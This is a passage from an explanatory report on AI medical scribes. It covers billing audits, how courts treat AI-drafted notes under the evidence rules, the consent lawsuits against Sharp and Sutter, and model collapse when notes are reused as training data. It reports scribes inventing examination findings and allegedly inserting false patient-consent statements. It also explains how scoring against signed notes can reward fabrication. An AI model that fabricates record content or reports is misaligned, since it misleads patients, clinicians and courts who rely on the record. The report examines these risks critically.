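Claims data cannot show whether the higher bills are accurate, because a claim for a real level 4 visit looks the same as a claim for an inflated one. Researchers would have to compare individual notes with what happened in the visits. They could record visits with and without an AI scribe, ideally assigning doctors at random to use one or not. Professional coders would then set a level for each visit twice, once from the recording and once from the signed note, without knowing which visits used a scribe or what the doctor billed.

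| Pattern | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Without a scribe, notes support lower levels than the recordings do. With one, the two match. | Scribes capture work that doctors used to leave out |
| With a scribe, notes support higher levels than the recordings do | The notes overstate the visits |
| Notes match the recordings, but the bills are higher than both | The problem lies in coding, not in the note |
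| Levels rise over time in recordings, notes and bills alike, with or without a scribe | Patients or medical practice have changed |

Several of these could be true at once, in different specialties or for different products. The comparison would also catch the ambiguous case in which a scribe lists a real illness that the doctor never addressed. For example, if a coder heard the patient mention her blood pressure in passing and the doctor move on, the coder would not count it.

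Recordings alone would not be enough for every visit. A doctor may read test results before the patient comes in, so researchers would need the audit trail to see whether anyone opened them. They would also need an independent measure of time spent outside the room. Recordings capture the silent physical examination worst, but it no longer counts toward the billing level.

Many institutions delete the transcript and never receive the audio, so the evidence for such audits is often gone, although Trilliant Health says it already exists because scribes create a digital record of every visit. Dai and colleagues propose that health systems compare random samples of audio with signed notes. A clinic could do that with a few hundred visits if it set the recordings aside before deletion. To find out what its doctors left out of their notes before they used scribes, it would also have to record some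 visits where no scribe was used.

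## The note as evidence in court

An insurer's auditor can decide alone how far to believe a note. In a jury trial, the judge first decides whether the jury may see the note (admissibility), and the jury then decides how far to believe it (weight). A note that is easy to admit can still deserve little weight.

Suppose the hypothetical arthritis patient sues her doctor. Her wrists got worse for months, and she says the doctor never looked at them. The doctor no longer remembers the visit, so the defense offers the signed note, which contains the line "No swelling in the wrists." The AI scribe made up that line, and the doctor didn't notice it when signing the note.

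The Federal Rules of Evidence govern trials in federal courts. Most malpractice suits are filed in state courts, but most states have modeled their rules on the federal ones.

### The business records exception

The line about her wrists is hearsay if the defense offers it to prove that they were not swollen. The defense would mainly rely on Rule 803(6), the business records exception, which applies to clinics as well as companies and covers opinions and diagnoses. Justia's *Rule 803* reprints the rule with the drafting committee's notes.

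| Requirement of Rule 803(6) | If the doctor felt the wrists and said so aloud | If nobody examined the wrists |
|---|---|---|
| Someone made the record at or near the time | Met | Met |
| The information came from someone with knowledge | Met | Not met, but the note looks the same |
| The clinic kept the record in the course of its regular work | Met | Met |
| Making such records was a regular practice | Met | Met |
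| A records custodian or other qualified witness confirms all this | Met | The custodian would probably confirm it in good faith |
| The opponent does not show that the source or method is untrustworthy | Probably met | Depends on what the patient's lawyer can prove |

Only the knowledge requirement clearly separates the true line from the invented one. The rule's drafters required firsthand knowledge but allowed a court to infer it from the statement or the circumstances. A judge would readily infer that a doctor who signed a line about a patient's wrists had looked at them. The records custodian can describe how the clinic produces its notes, often in a written certificate, but knows nothing about this visit.

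The invented line will therefore usually be admitted unless the patient's lawyer challenges it. The current text of Rule 803 puts the burden of showing untrustworthiness on the party opposing admission. Richter, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, describes this as a chance to show that particular circumstances make a presumptively admissible record untrustworthy.

General error rates would probably not be enough to keep a note out of evidence. Fox and colleagues found an important error in 31.3 percent of AI drafts, but if a draft has 40 sentences, that is only about one error per 100 sentences. Courts have also long admitted notes like those in Berdahl and colleagues' study, which described many examinations that observers could not confirm. A lawyer challenging the note would have a stronger argument with proof that the visit took place by telephone, or that the clinic knew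 its scribe filled in examinations nobody had performed. Even then, the judge might strike only the disputed line and admit the rest of the note.

A motive to protect the clinic can also count against a record. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a train engineer's accident report because the railroad had prepared it for litigation, not for running trains. Most of a clinical note serves the patient's care, but a line such as "Risks discussed, patient understood" may serve mainly to defend against a lawsuit. If software adds that line to every note, an opponent can compare it to the engineer's report. The comparison has limits, because the committee that drafted the Federal Rules of Evidence did not want to exclude every self-serving record. It quoted a judge's warning that such a rule would exclude almost any grocer's account book.

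### Does the signature make the note the doctor's statement?

The argument for treating an AI-drafted note like any other note begins with why courts trust business records, which is that a person with knowledge makes them in the routine course of work. A language model has no knowledge of the patient, but the doctor does, and adopts the model's text by signing it. Under this argument, the note is therefore the doctor's statement, and the software is only a writing tool, like a typewriter.

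Rule 803(6), which governs business records, covers records made by a person with knowledge and also records that someone else makes from information that person supplies. If the doctor says "no swelling here" while feeling the wrists and the scribe writes it down, the line qualifies. A line the scribe invents does not meet this condition, because nobody supplied the information.

The drafters discussed a similar gap in *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), in which a New York court excluded a police report based on a bystander's account. Unlike the officer, the bystander had no duty to be accurate, and recording the account carefully could not make it reliable. The police report did record what someone had said, whereas an AI-drafted note may include statements that no one made.

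The premise that a model has no knowledge is also right, but it oddly means that text produced only by a machine is not hearsay. CustomsMobile's *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay* defines a statement under federal law as an assertion by a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to a map marker that Google Earth had placed automatically. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, also considers the hearsay rule a poor fit for AI output, because nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

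The defense needs the wrist line to be the doctor's own statement. If it were purely machine output, the hearsay rule would not exclude it, but it would be no evidence about this patient's wrists, because it would reflect only what notes of this kind usually contain. The map marker, by contrast, was useful because it reflected real coordinates.

People routinely take responsibility for letters that their assistants wrote, and courts would probably treat a doctor's signature on an AI-drafted note the same way. A doctor could object that they never meant to assert a line they hadn't read, and according to the drafters' notes in Justia's *Rule 801*, nothing is an assertion unless someone intended it as one. But a doctor who signs a note knows that readers will take every line as the doctor's own. If courts accepted the objection, doctors could disown any inconvenient line by saying they hadn't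 read it.

But signing the note cannot give the doctor knowledge of an examination that never happened. The drafters' introduction to *Article VIII. Hearsay* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2013) lists perception, memory and narration as the things to consider in judging testimony. A doctor who writes a note from scratch does all three. When a scribe drafts the note, the doctor can still check it against memory, but this doctor did not check the wrist line. The argument therefore shows that the doctor is answerable for the line, but not that anyone saw the wrists. A judge who knew how the line was written should exclude it if the defense offered it as proof of the examination.

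Rule 803(5), on recorded recollection, makes the same distinction. It applies when a witness once knew something but can no longer remember it well enough to testify. The lawyer may read out a record that the witness "made or adopted" while the memory was fresh, provided the record accurately reflects what the witness knew. A doctor could try to show that accuracy by testifying that they habitually check every line before signing, but a doctor who usually skims could not honestly say so.

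The note can also influence a trial without going to the jury. Rule 703 lets expert witnesses rely on inadmissible material if experts in their field would reasonably rely on it. A rheumatologist testifying for the defense could base an opinion partly on the note's line about the wrist, although the rule strictly limits what the expert may tell the jury about it.

### The patient's words inside the note

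The same note contains the line "Morning stiffness lasts about 20 minutes." If a lawyer offers the line to prove how long the stiffness lasted, it contains two statements, one by the patient to the doctor and one by the doctor in the note. Rule 805 allows hearsay within hearsay only if an exception covers each statement. The business records exception covers the doctor's statement but not the patient's, because the patient has no duty to the clinic to keep accurate records.

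The hearsay exception in Rule 803(4) covers what patients say for the purpose of diagnosis or treatment, including their history, their symptoms and the general cause of those symptoms. The drafters reasoned that patients have a strong motive to tell the truth to someone who is treating them. The exception does not ordinarily cover statements about fault, so a patient's statement that a car hit him qualifies, but his statement that the driver ran a red light does not. Since AI scribes often record more of the conversation than doctors used to, their drafts may contain more remarks about who was at fault.

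An AI scribe does not add another layer of hearsay, because it is not a person. But Rule 803(4), the hearsay exception for statements made for medical diagnosis or treatment, depends on the patient having said something. If the scribe records the doctor's question about chest pain as the patient's complaint, she never made that statement, so her motive to be truthful does not make the entry reliable.

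When the patient is suing, the defense does not need Rule 803(4), because under Rule 801(d)(2) a party's own statement is not hearsay when the other side offers it. A scribe that confuses two speakers can therefore create a false admission. If a patient with a note like Rebecca Green's sued, the defense could offer the line about psychedelic mushrooms as the patient's own words, and the patient would have to persuade the jury that the scribe had made a mistake.

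Courts often treat a competent interpreter as a conduit, so the interpreted words count as the speaker's own. That works only if the interpreter preserves the meaning. In Rabotin and colleagues' scene, the interpreter left out the question about black stools. A lawyer could similarly object to treating an AI scribe as a conduit, since a language model selects and rewords what people say.

### When the other side offers the doctor's note

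The note is much easier to admit when the patient offers it against the doctor. Rule 801(d)(2) also covers statements that a party has adopted, and it does not require firsthand knowledge or any showing of trustworthiness. The patient's lawyer can point to the doctor's signature as evidence that the doctor adopted the note.

If the scribe had instead invented "Both wrists swollen" and the doctor had sent the patient home without changing her treatment, the doctor could tell the jury that the line was false but could not have it excluded as hearsay. An invented abnormal finding can be admitted against the doctor with almost no test, whereas the doctor can rely on an invented normal finding only if it meets the conditions of a hearsay exception. If the doctor is an employee, the note is usually admissible against the clinic too. An unsigned draft is harder to use this way because nobody has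 adopted it.

A recent rule change makes clinical notes more useful as evidence in cases where the doctor is only a witness, such as a patient's suit against a drug company. Under an amendment that the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) set to take effect on December 1, 2026, a witness's earlier statement is not hearsay if it is inconsistent with the witness's testimony and the other side can cross-examine the witness about it. The American Association for Justice's *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(1)(A)* (2024) explains that the rule previously covered only inconsistent statements made under oath at a formal proceeding. A lawyer could use an ordinary clinical note to attack a doctor's credibility, but could not rely on this rule to offer the note as proof of what it said.

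If the treating doctor testifies that the wrists were swollen, the drug company can offer the note's line "No swelling in the wrists" as proof that they were not. The American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024* notes that a witness must normally get a chance to explain or deny an inconsistent statement before the other side brings in outside evidence of it. That protection assumes the witness knows something about the statement. A doctor who never noticed the line cannot explain why the software added it, though the doctor can deny having examined the wrists that day.

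### Authentication

A party also has to show that a document is what the party claims it is. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. A custodian's testimony and the doctor's electronic signature would easily show that this was the note the doctor signed that day, so the note would satisfy the rule even though the wrist line is false.

If a lawyer offers an AI scribe's transcript as an accurate record of the conversation, one way to authenticate it is to describe the system and show that it produces an accurate result, under Rule 901(b)(9). An expert could explain how the software works and how often it makes transcription errors. Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate some electronic records, potentially including the audit trail, with a written certificate instead of a live witness. The Advisory Committee stresses that the other side can still argue that the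 information is unreliable.

Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the line between a genuine document and an accurate one. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay on federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026, discusses this criticism and a warning that abolishing the rule could make simple machine-generated evidence harder to authenticate.

### Cross-examination and weight

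Once the judge has admitted the note, the patient's lawyer can try to make the jury doubt the line recording no wrist swelling. In 60 of 100 hypothetical visits like hers, the doctor examines the wrists and the note correctly records no swelling. If the same line wrongly appears in 2 of the other 40 notes, 60 of the 62 notes containing it are right (97 percent). If it wrongly appears in 20, 60 of 80 are right (75 percent). The lawyer can therefore cast doubt on the line without proving it false, by showing how easily such a line could appear when nobody had examined the patient.

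An undisputed error elsewhere in the note is a good place for the lawyer to start. Suppose the scribe recorded the patient's sister's psoriasis as the patient's own. The lawyer could ask whether the doctor read that sentence before signing. If so, the doctor's reading does not catch every mistake, and if not, the doctor may not have read the line about the wrist either. The doctor could fairly answer that confusing two sisters is very different from inventing an examination.

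An earlier error of the same kind would be much more damaging. If the doctor had once signed a note that reported examination findings from a telephone visit with this patient, the jury would know that the scribe had invented at least one examination and that the doctor had missed it. Notes about other patients might reveal a wider pattern, but the lawyer would first have to persuade the judge that they were relevant and that the court could protect those patients' privacy.

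Cloned passages are most useful to a lawyer when something else in the record contradicts them. In PSNet's motorcycle crash case, a lawyer could read the doctors' repeated "moves all extremities" aloud next to the nurse's entry that the patient could not move his legs. Identical notes about a stable patient prove much less, and when an AI draft is freshly worded, the lawyer has no repetition to point to.

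The audit trail may show how long the doctor had the draft open. Suppose the doctor opened a 700-word draft at 5:41:10 p.m. and signed it at 5:41:18. Nobody can read 700 words carefully in eight seconds, but the doctor might have read the draft earlier in the scribe's phone app, which could have a separate log. The audit trail can also help the defense. If the doctor had deleted a knee examination that never happened and changed "no redness" to "no swelling" in the line about the wrist, the jury would have good reason to think the doctor had considered that line.

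Rule 803(7) also lets a party offer the absence of an entry to prove that something did not happen, if the clinic regularly recorded such things. Suppose a doctor examines the wrists in 90 of 100 visits, mostly without speaking, and the scribe leaves out 9 of those examinations. Nineteen notes would then show no wrist examination, although the doctor had performed one in 9 of those visits. Anyone who took the missing entry as proof of neglect would be wrong almost half the time.

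A lawyer cannot question the software about why it added a sentence to a note. A vendor's engineer could explain how the product works and how often it makes mistakes, but probably not what led it to write that sentence. A recording of the visit might help if it still exists and the lawyer can get it. In one dispute that was not about malpractice, a court rejected a patient's claim to a recording of her visit, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*.

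### Proposed Rule 707

In August 2025, the Advisory Committee published a proposed Rule 707 on "machine-generated" evidence for public comment. The rule would apply when a party offers such evidence without an expert and the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The party would then have to meet the standards for expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. The committee wanted to prevent parties from avoiding those standards by having someone run a program and report its output.

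Many commenters thought the wording was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that, taken literally, it would cover a computer printout. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead.

Commenters also disagreed about whether courts needed the rule. One witness, whose testimony is in a U.S. Courts (2026) hearing packet, had found no case by January 2026 in which anyone tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

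In May 2026, the Advisory Committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence, added a requirement to notify the other side, and required an expert except in exceptional circumstances. But it decided not to publish the new version for comment yet. Its parent committee took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

The Advisory Committee planned to consult technology experts at its next meeting, which PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) lists for October 15 in Boston. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* urged the committee to ask whether parties can properly test AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine. No version of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is in force. Bloomberg Law's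 *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Even if the committee adopted its latest draft, the rule would probably not apply to most of a signed note. A patient's account of her stiffness is not expert opinion, and neither is a plain observation that a wrist looks swollen. A diagnosis is expert opinion, but a doctor who considered and signed it can testify to it as their own opinion.

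The rule would fit better if a party offered an unsigned AI draft to prove a diagnosis, or if the doctor had signed the note but admitted forming no view of the diagnosis in it. It is less clear whether the rule would apply if the doctor testified but could not explain the software, because the draft rule covers AI evidence offered "without an expert witness," and a rheumatologist is an expert on joint disease but not on language models.

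If the rule did apply, many AI scribes would have trouble meeting it. Under the committee's draft guidance, judges should consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A clinic that had deleted the audio and transcript could not show how the scribe produced a particular line.

The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes. It concerns inauthentic evidence that generative AI has "fabricated, in whole or in part." It does not seem to cover the invented wrist examination, because that line appears in the genuine note that the doctor signed. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted its own rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to release the text in November 2026.

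### The lawsuits against Sharp, Sutter and MemorialCare

In a California lawsuit, *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, Jose Saucedo alleges that an AI scribe added a false sentence to his medical record. He had an appointment at a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic in San Diego in July 2025 and says he learned only from reading his notes that the clinic had recorded it. In late November he filed a proposed class action in state court, according to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* in Becker's Hospital Review. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it.

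According to KPBS (2025), Saucedo alleges that Abridge, the scribe Sharp used, automatically inserted statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented," even when this had not happened. HealthExec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent* says the clinic itself is accused of marking down consent instead of asking for it. Saucedo also alleges that the app sent the audio to Abridge's servers, where the company's employees could review it.

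When Saucedo contacted Sharp, the clinic allegedly apologized, acknowledged the recording, and told him that the audio would stay on the vendor's servers for about 30 days and that nobody could delete it immediately at his request, according to technology vendor Glacis's summary of the complaint, *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*.

Saucedo wants damages and a correction to his medical records. According to ArcaMax, the suit cites a state law that allows $5,000 per violation. ArcaMax also reports that Sharp called safety and privacy its top priorities and said it could not comment on pending litigation. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that Abridge is not a defendant and that the plaintiff's side alleges the violation occurred at the moment of recording, before anyone stored or used the audio. These accounts date from early in the case and describe allegations, not court findings.

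If Sharp offered the consent sentence to prove that Saucedo had agreed, it would face the same problem as the defense with the wrist line, and would need someone who knew that he had been asked. If the software added the sentence to every note, it would appear whether or not anyone had asked him, so it would not be evidence of consent. A signed consent form or testimony from the person who asked him would be much better evidence.

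Saucedo could use the same sentence against Sharp without a hearsay problem, because he would be offering it to show what his record contained, not to prove that the sentence was true. The recording might have captured a request for consent, but on a 30-day deletion schedule, the audio of a July visit would probably have been gone by the time he sued. His case is in state court, so the federal rules do not apply. California's business records exception is stricter on one point, because it requires the party offering a record to show that its sources and method of preparation were trustworthy.

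Three other patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two California health systems, on April 8, 2026, and want to represent a wider class of patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI Lawsuit Highlights Importance of Patient Consent* names the case *Washington et al v. Sutter Health*. The plaintiffs allege that staff used Abridge to record their visits within the previous six months without clear notice, according to Ars Technica's *Californians sue over AI tool that records doctor visits* (2026). They filed in federal court in San Francisco, TechTarget reports, so the Federal Rules of Evidence would govern any note that either side offered to prove what the patients had agreed to.

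## AI-drafted notes as training data for later models

A developer who trains a model on a million notes faces no one like the patient's lawyer in a lawsuit, who has a reason to look for false lines. If an AI scribe invented "No swelling in the wrists" and a doctor signed the note, a later model may learn from that line as though somebody had examined them.

### How a false line becomes a correct answer

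Developers use notes in at least four ways, and the invented line does different damage in each.

| Use | What developers take from the note | Effect of the invented line |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | All of its text | The model sees one more normal finding with no examination behind it |
| Labels | A fact, such as "wrists normal" | The fact becomes the correct answer for this patient |
| Reference answers | The whole note, as a model of what to write | A new scribe loses points for leaving the line out |
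| Edits | The differences between draft and signed note | The doctor left the line alone, so it counts as approved |

In pretraining, a language model learns how clinicians write by predicting words in a large body of text. Developers trained ClinicalBERT this way on clinical notes, according to *Structured Semantics from Unstructured Notes* (2025). *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) describes turning hospital notes into questions about what would happen to a patient next, with the answers, which serve as labels, drawn from the patient's later record. The notes came from MIMIC, a research database of records from a Boston hospital with the patients' identities removed. Microsoft states on its product page for DAX Copilot that the scribe was trained on more than 10 million encounters, according to *The new narrative medicine*.

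Using signed notes as reference answers can directly reward fabrication. Suppose a signed note contains 20 statements, including the invented wrist finding, and a developer scores new scribes by how many of the 20 they reproduce. A scribe that records only the 19 true statements scores 95 percent, while one that also invents a normal wrist examination scores 100 percent, so the developer picks the second scribe.

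A signed note may also stay close to the draft. Taylor reports that in the California pilot, physicians changed a median of 9.0 percent of the words in drafts that had editing data. A new AI scribe tested against such notes would score higher if its wording resembled the old scribe's.

### Learning from clinicians' edits

Expert edits can be useful training data because they show what the model got wrong. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023) reported better summaries after training on physicians' corrections to AI-written accounts of visits. But a correction that improves the record can also teach a model to fabricate.

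If a doctor feels a patient's wrists in silence, finds them swollen, and types "Both wrists swollen" into the draft, the note becomes more accurate. But a model trained on this example gets a transcript that never mentions wrists and, as the correct output, a note that says they are swollen. Enough examples like this would teach the model to add findings nobody mentioned.

Such edits are common, according to *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the scribe vendor Abridge and two universities. They analyzed the assessment and plan sections of 30,000 real AI-drafted notes from more than 50 specialties, and estimate that over 45 percent of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs did not support. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edit the assessment and plan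 most heavily, so the figure may not hold for other sections.

To test the effect of training on edited drafts, Jeong and colleagues had three small models summarize hospital stays from MIMIC. GPT-5.5 then edited each summary to match what the clinician had written, as a substitute for real edits. After training on the edited versions, the models included more of what clinicians considered important but also made more unsupported statements. Their scores on a five-point accuracy scale fell from 3.39 to 1.94, from 2.92 to 1.95, and from 2.32 to 2.14.

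Undoing the unsupported edits before training largely prevented the decline and kept much of the improvement. Nurse practitioners compared summaries of ten hospital stays and judged that models trained this way wrote summaries at least as well supported as the original models' in nine. They judged the original models' summaries better supported than those from models trained on the raw edits in eight of the ten.

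This filter checks only what clinicians changed, so if a doctor overlooks an invented line, it stays in the training data.

### Model collapse and why rare cases go first

Model collapse is the decline of models that train on text written by earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known experiment in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that replacement, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text poorly. Perplexity started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points when later models saw none of the original articles. The rise was minor when each generation kept a random 10 percent of the original articles.

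Rare cases disappear first because a limited sample can miss them. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 notes mentions a certain disease, and that a model which has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 new notes. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If the next model trains only on those notes, it cannot learn about the disease, and neither can any model after it. For a disease mentioned in 1 of every 10 notes, the chance of this is practically zero.

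The usual methods of generating text make this worse. *ForTIFAI* (2025) explains that many of them favor the most probable wording, so even a perfect model would write about common things too often and rare things too seldom.

### Replacing human text or adding to it

In these experiments, the results depend heavily on whether the earlier data is kept. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained a series of small language models on children's stories. Errors grew with every round when each model's output replaced the previous stories, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier stories.

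They also proved a version of this result for a simple statistical model. If new data replace the old, each round adds one unit of error, so ten rounds add 10 units. If the data accumulate, the newest batch at round *i* is only 1/*i* of the total and adds 1/*i*² units of error. The total error, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., reaches about 1.55 units after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that some kinds of model can collapse severely even when the original data remain in the training set. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. That result is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof, because a model's errors can stay within a limit without ever falling as low as they would have with clean data.

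Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. They consider the most alarming predictions unrealistic because nobody deletes all human text after training a model. But they do expect models to lose some rare cases, and say it is unclear how many or how quickly. Losing rare cases matters more in medicine than in most fields, because a model that handles only common illnesses will fail the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

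### Experiments on medical text

The most extensive medical test is by He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 790 clinical documents and had it write new ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original GPT-2 only on those new documents, and repeated the process. Nobody reviewed the text between rounds. The real documents contained 656 different medical terms, the first synthetic set 464, and the fourth 222. In a similar experiment with X-ray reports, masses, nodules and fractures had vanished from the sampled reports by the fourth generation.

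A larger model, Qwen3-8B, failed in a different way on the records of 1,000 glaucoma patients. Its vocabulary more than tripled as irrelevant words appeared, so a hospital that tracked only the variety of words would have seen an improvement. However, terms for the types of glaucoma became 78.5 percent less frequent.

GPT-2 was inventing patients, whereas an AI scribe works from a real visit, so it can record a rare disease the patient talks about even if that disease is uncommon in its training data. In a closer comparison, He and colleagues had models write reports on real chest X-rays, with each model trained on the previous model's reports. After four generations, the share of reports with unique wording had fallen from 96.2 to 0.9 percent, so access to real images did not prevent the collapse. The results for particular diseases are less trustworthy, because He and colleagues report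 both that the last model called 95.2 percent of the X-rays normal and that it found a collapsed lung in 95.2 percent of them.

They then varied how much real text each generation received, using 5,000 X-ray reports per round.

| Training text | Perplexity on real reports after four generations |
|---|---|
| 75% real | 6.2 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| All synthetic | 211.5 |
| All synthetic, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |

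The model trained only on real reports scored about 5.4, so by this measure even 25 percent real text prevented most of the damage. More synthetic text did not help. But a model that predicts real reports fairly well can still write monotonous ones. With 25 percent real text, the generated reports used only 43 different words, or 93 if the researchers first selected the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones.

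Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, got milder results than He and colleagues by basing every synthetic note on a real one. They had three small models rewrite 4.6 million MIMIC notes. Other models trained on the rewritten notes predicted deaths and readmissions about as well as models trained on the originals, but were 4 to 10 percent worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on fine detail. When a model rewrote its own rewrites five times, coding performance declined gradually and did not collapse. This was a gentler test than He and colleagues' because the rewriting model never trained on its own output.

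Rewritten notes even helped with rare diagnoses when Liu, Soni and Nguyen added them to the human notes. For 391 codes that each appeared only ten times, the models' score rose from 0.036 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new score is still poor, but it shows that AI text does not always erase rare cases. The codes in this study came from real records, so the models were learning new wordings for known answers. If an AI scribe invents a finding and a developer uses it as a label, the model is trained on a wrong answer.

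### How much of an archive is AI-drafted?

Suppose a hospital's ten-year archive has the same amount of text from each year, and AI scribes drafted half the notes from the last two years. If those notes are of ordinary length, they make up one year's worth of text, or 10 percent of the archive.

However, a developer may prefer recent notes to the whole archive, because drugs, guidelines and billing codes change. Copying raises the share of AI-drafted text further. Suppose a fifth of the text in the other notes from those two years came from AI drafts that clinicians had pasted in.

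| Notes the developer uses | AI-drafted notes only | With copied AI text |
|---|---|---|
| All ten years | 10% | 12% |
| Last five years | 20% | 24% |
| Last two years | 50% | 60% |

Removing duplicates can also raise the AI share of the full archive. If half of the human-written text repeats earlier notes, roughly as at Penn Medicine, and none of the AI-drafted text does, deleting the repeats leaves 4.5 years' worth of human text and one year's worth of AI text. The AI share rises from 10 to 18 percent.

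Hospital archives keep their old notes, so they resemble the experiments in which new data are added to old data. A developer who trains only on recent notes comes closer to the experiments in which new data replace the old, even though the older notes still exist. Tags recording who or what wrote each passage would let developers choose how much human-written and AI-drafted text to use.

### Evidence from real hospitals

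Evidence from working clinics covers the early steps of this process. Hospitals have widely adopted AI scribes, and doctors sign the drafts with most of the wording intact, though their edits often add information the model never had. The evidence for the later steps, in which models train on those notes and lose information about rare diseases, comes from experiments that sped up the process and left out clinician review. Shih (2026), in *Clinical Model Autophagy*, wants hospitals to keep separate stores of notes written without AI, but describes the clinical consequences as speculative and not yet observed at scale.

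Even a real decline in rare diagnoses would be hard to interpret. If a condition appeared less often in notes after a hospital adopted AI scribes, the scribes might be omitting it, but the hospital might also be seeing different patients or coding diagnoses differently.

### Could reviewed AI notes be better training data?

Human notes are a poor standard for clean training data, because Berdahl and colleagues found unconfirmed examinations in them and older archives contain a lot of copied text. A scribe's draft, made from the conversation and corrected by the doctor, might match the visit better than a note typed from memory late at night. *For the record* cites research in which review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent.

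That figure may not apply to AI scribes. Speech recognition often produces an odd word that readers notice, while a language model's mistakes tend to read smoothly. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* cites a comparison in which AI-written hospital discharge narratives looked acceptable but contained more errors than physicians' versions, and more harmful ones. Physicians also differ in how much they edit. In Taylor's pilot, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent across individual physicians, so a "reviewed" note can be lightly or heavily edited.

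Selecting good synthetic text also does not guarantee that models will keep improving over many rounds of training. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that, in experiments on mathematical reasoning, models trained on a fixed amount of filtered synthetic data each round improved at first and then got worse. They held up better when the amount grew each round.

The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. If a thousand doctors each make different mistakes, many of those mistakes may average out in a model trained on their notes. But if one AI scribe drafts all the notes and tends to record what patients report as examination findings, the same mistake recurs throughout the data and looks like normal practice. Templates that fill in normal examinations have long caused a similar problem in human notes, so AI scribes differ from them only in degree.

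Reviewed AI notes could therefore be better for some purposes and worse for others. A fuller history may help a model predict who will return to the hospital, even if a few examination findings are false. But notes used to train the next AI scribe should match the visit sentence by sentence, and a developer cannot check that from the signed note alone once the hospital has deleted the transcript.

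## Attestation: what a clinician's signature can and cannot guarantee

After a hospital deletes the transcript, the clinician's signature is the main assurance that a note is true. Signing is the usual form of attestation, a clinician's formal statement that a note is accurate or that they have reviewed it. Those are different claims, and a signature can also mean something weaker than either.

### Three meanings of a signature

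If the arthritis patient's doctor signs the note containing the invented line "No swelling in the wrists," the signature could mean any of three things.

| What the doctor might mean | Could it be true if nobody examined the wrists? | What could test it later |
|---|---|---|
| "I am responsible for this note" | Yes | The signature itself |
| "I have read this note" | Yes, if the doctor read the line and missed the mistake | The audit trail, roughly |
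| "I know this note to be true" | No | A recording or a witness, if there is one |

Courts mostly need only the first meaning, because doctors who sign a note adopt its text whether or not they have read it. A patient or the next clinician would prefer the third, but even a careful doctor cannot always offer it. Doctors can know what they felt on examination and what they concluded, but for the history they can know only what they heard the patient say. In Rabotin and colleagues' scene with the interpreter, a doctor could have read every line, remembered the visit perfectly, and still signed a false denial of black stools.

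Doctors also forget details of a visit over time. In its *Signature Requirement Questions and Answers*, the Medicare contractor Noridian expects doctors in most cases to sign notes when they provide the service. A doctor who signs Monday's notes on Friday can still read them all, but may no longer remember which patient had swollen wrists.

### What Medicare asks for

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) publishes a manual for the contractors who audit Medicare claims. Its *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024), which contains the current signature rules, defines a handwritten signature as a mark signifying "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". Because of the "or", a doctor who accepts responsibility for a note without knowing whether it is true seems to meet the definition.

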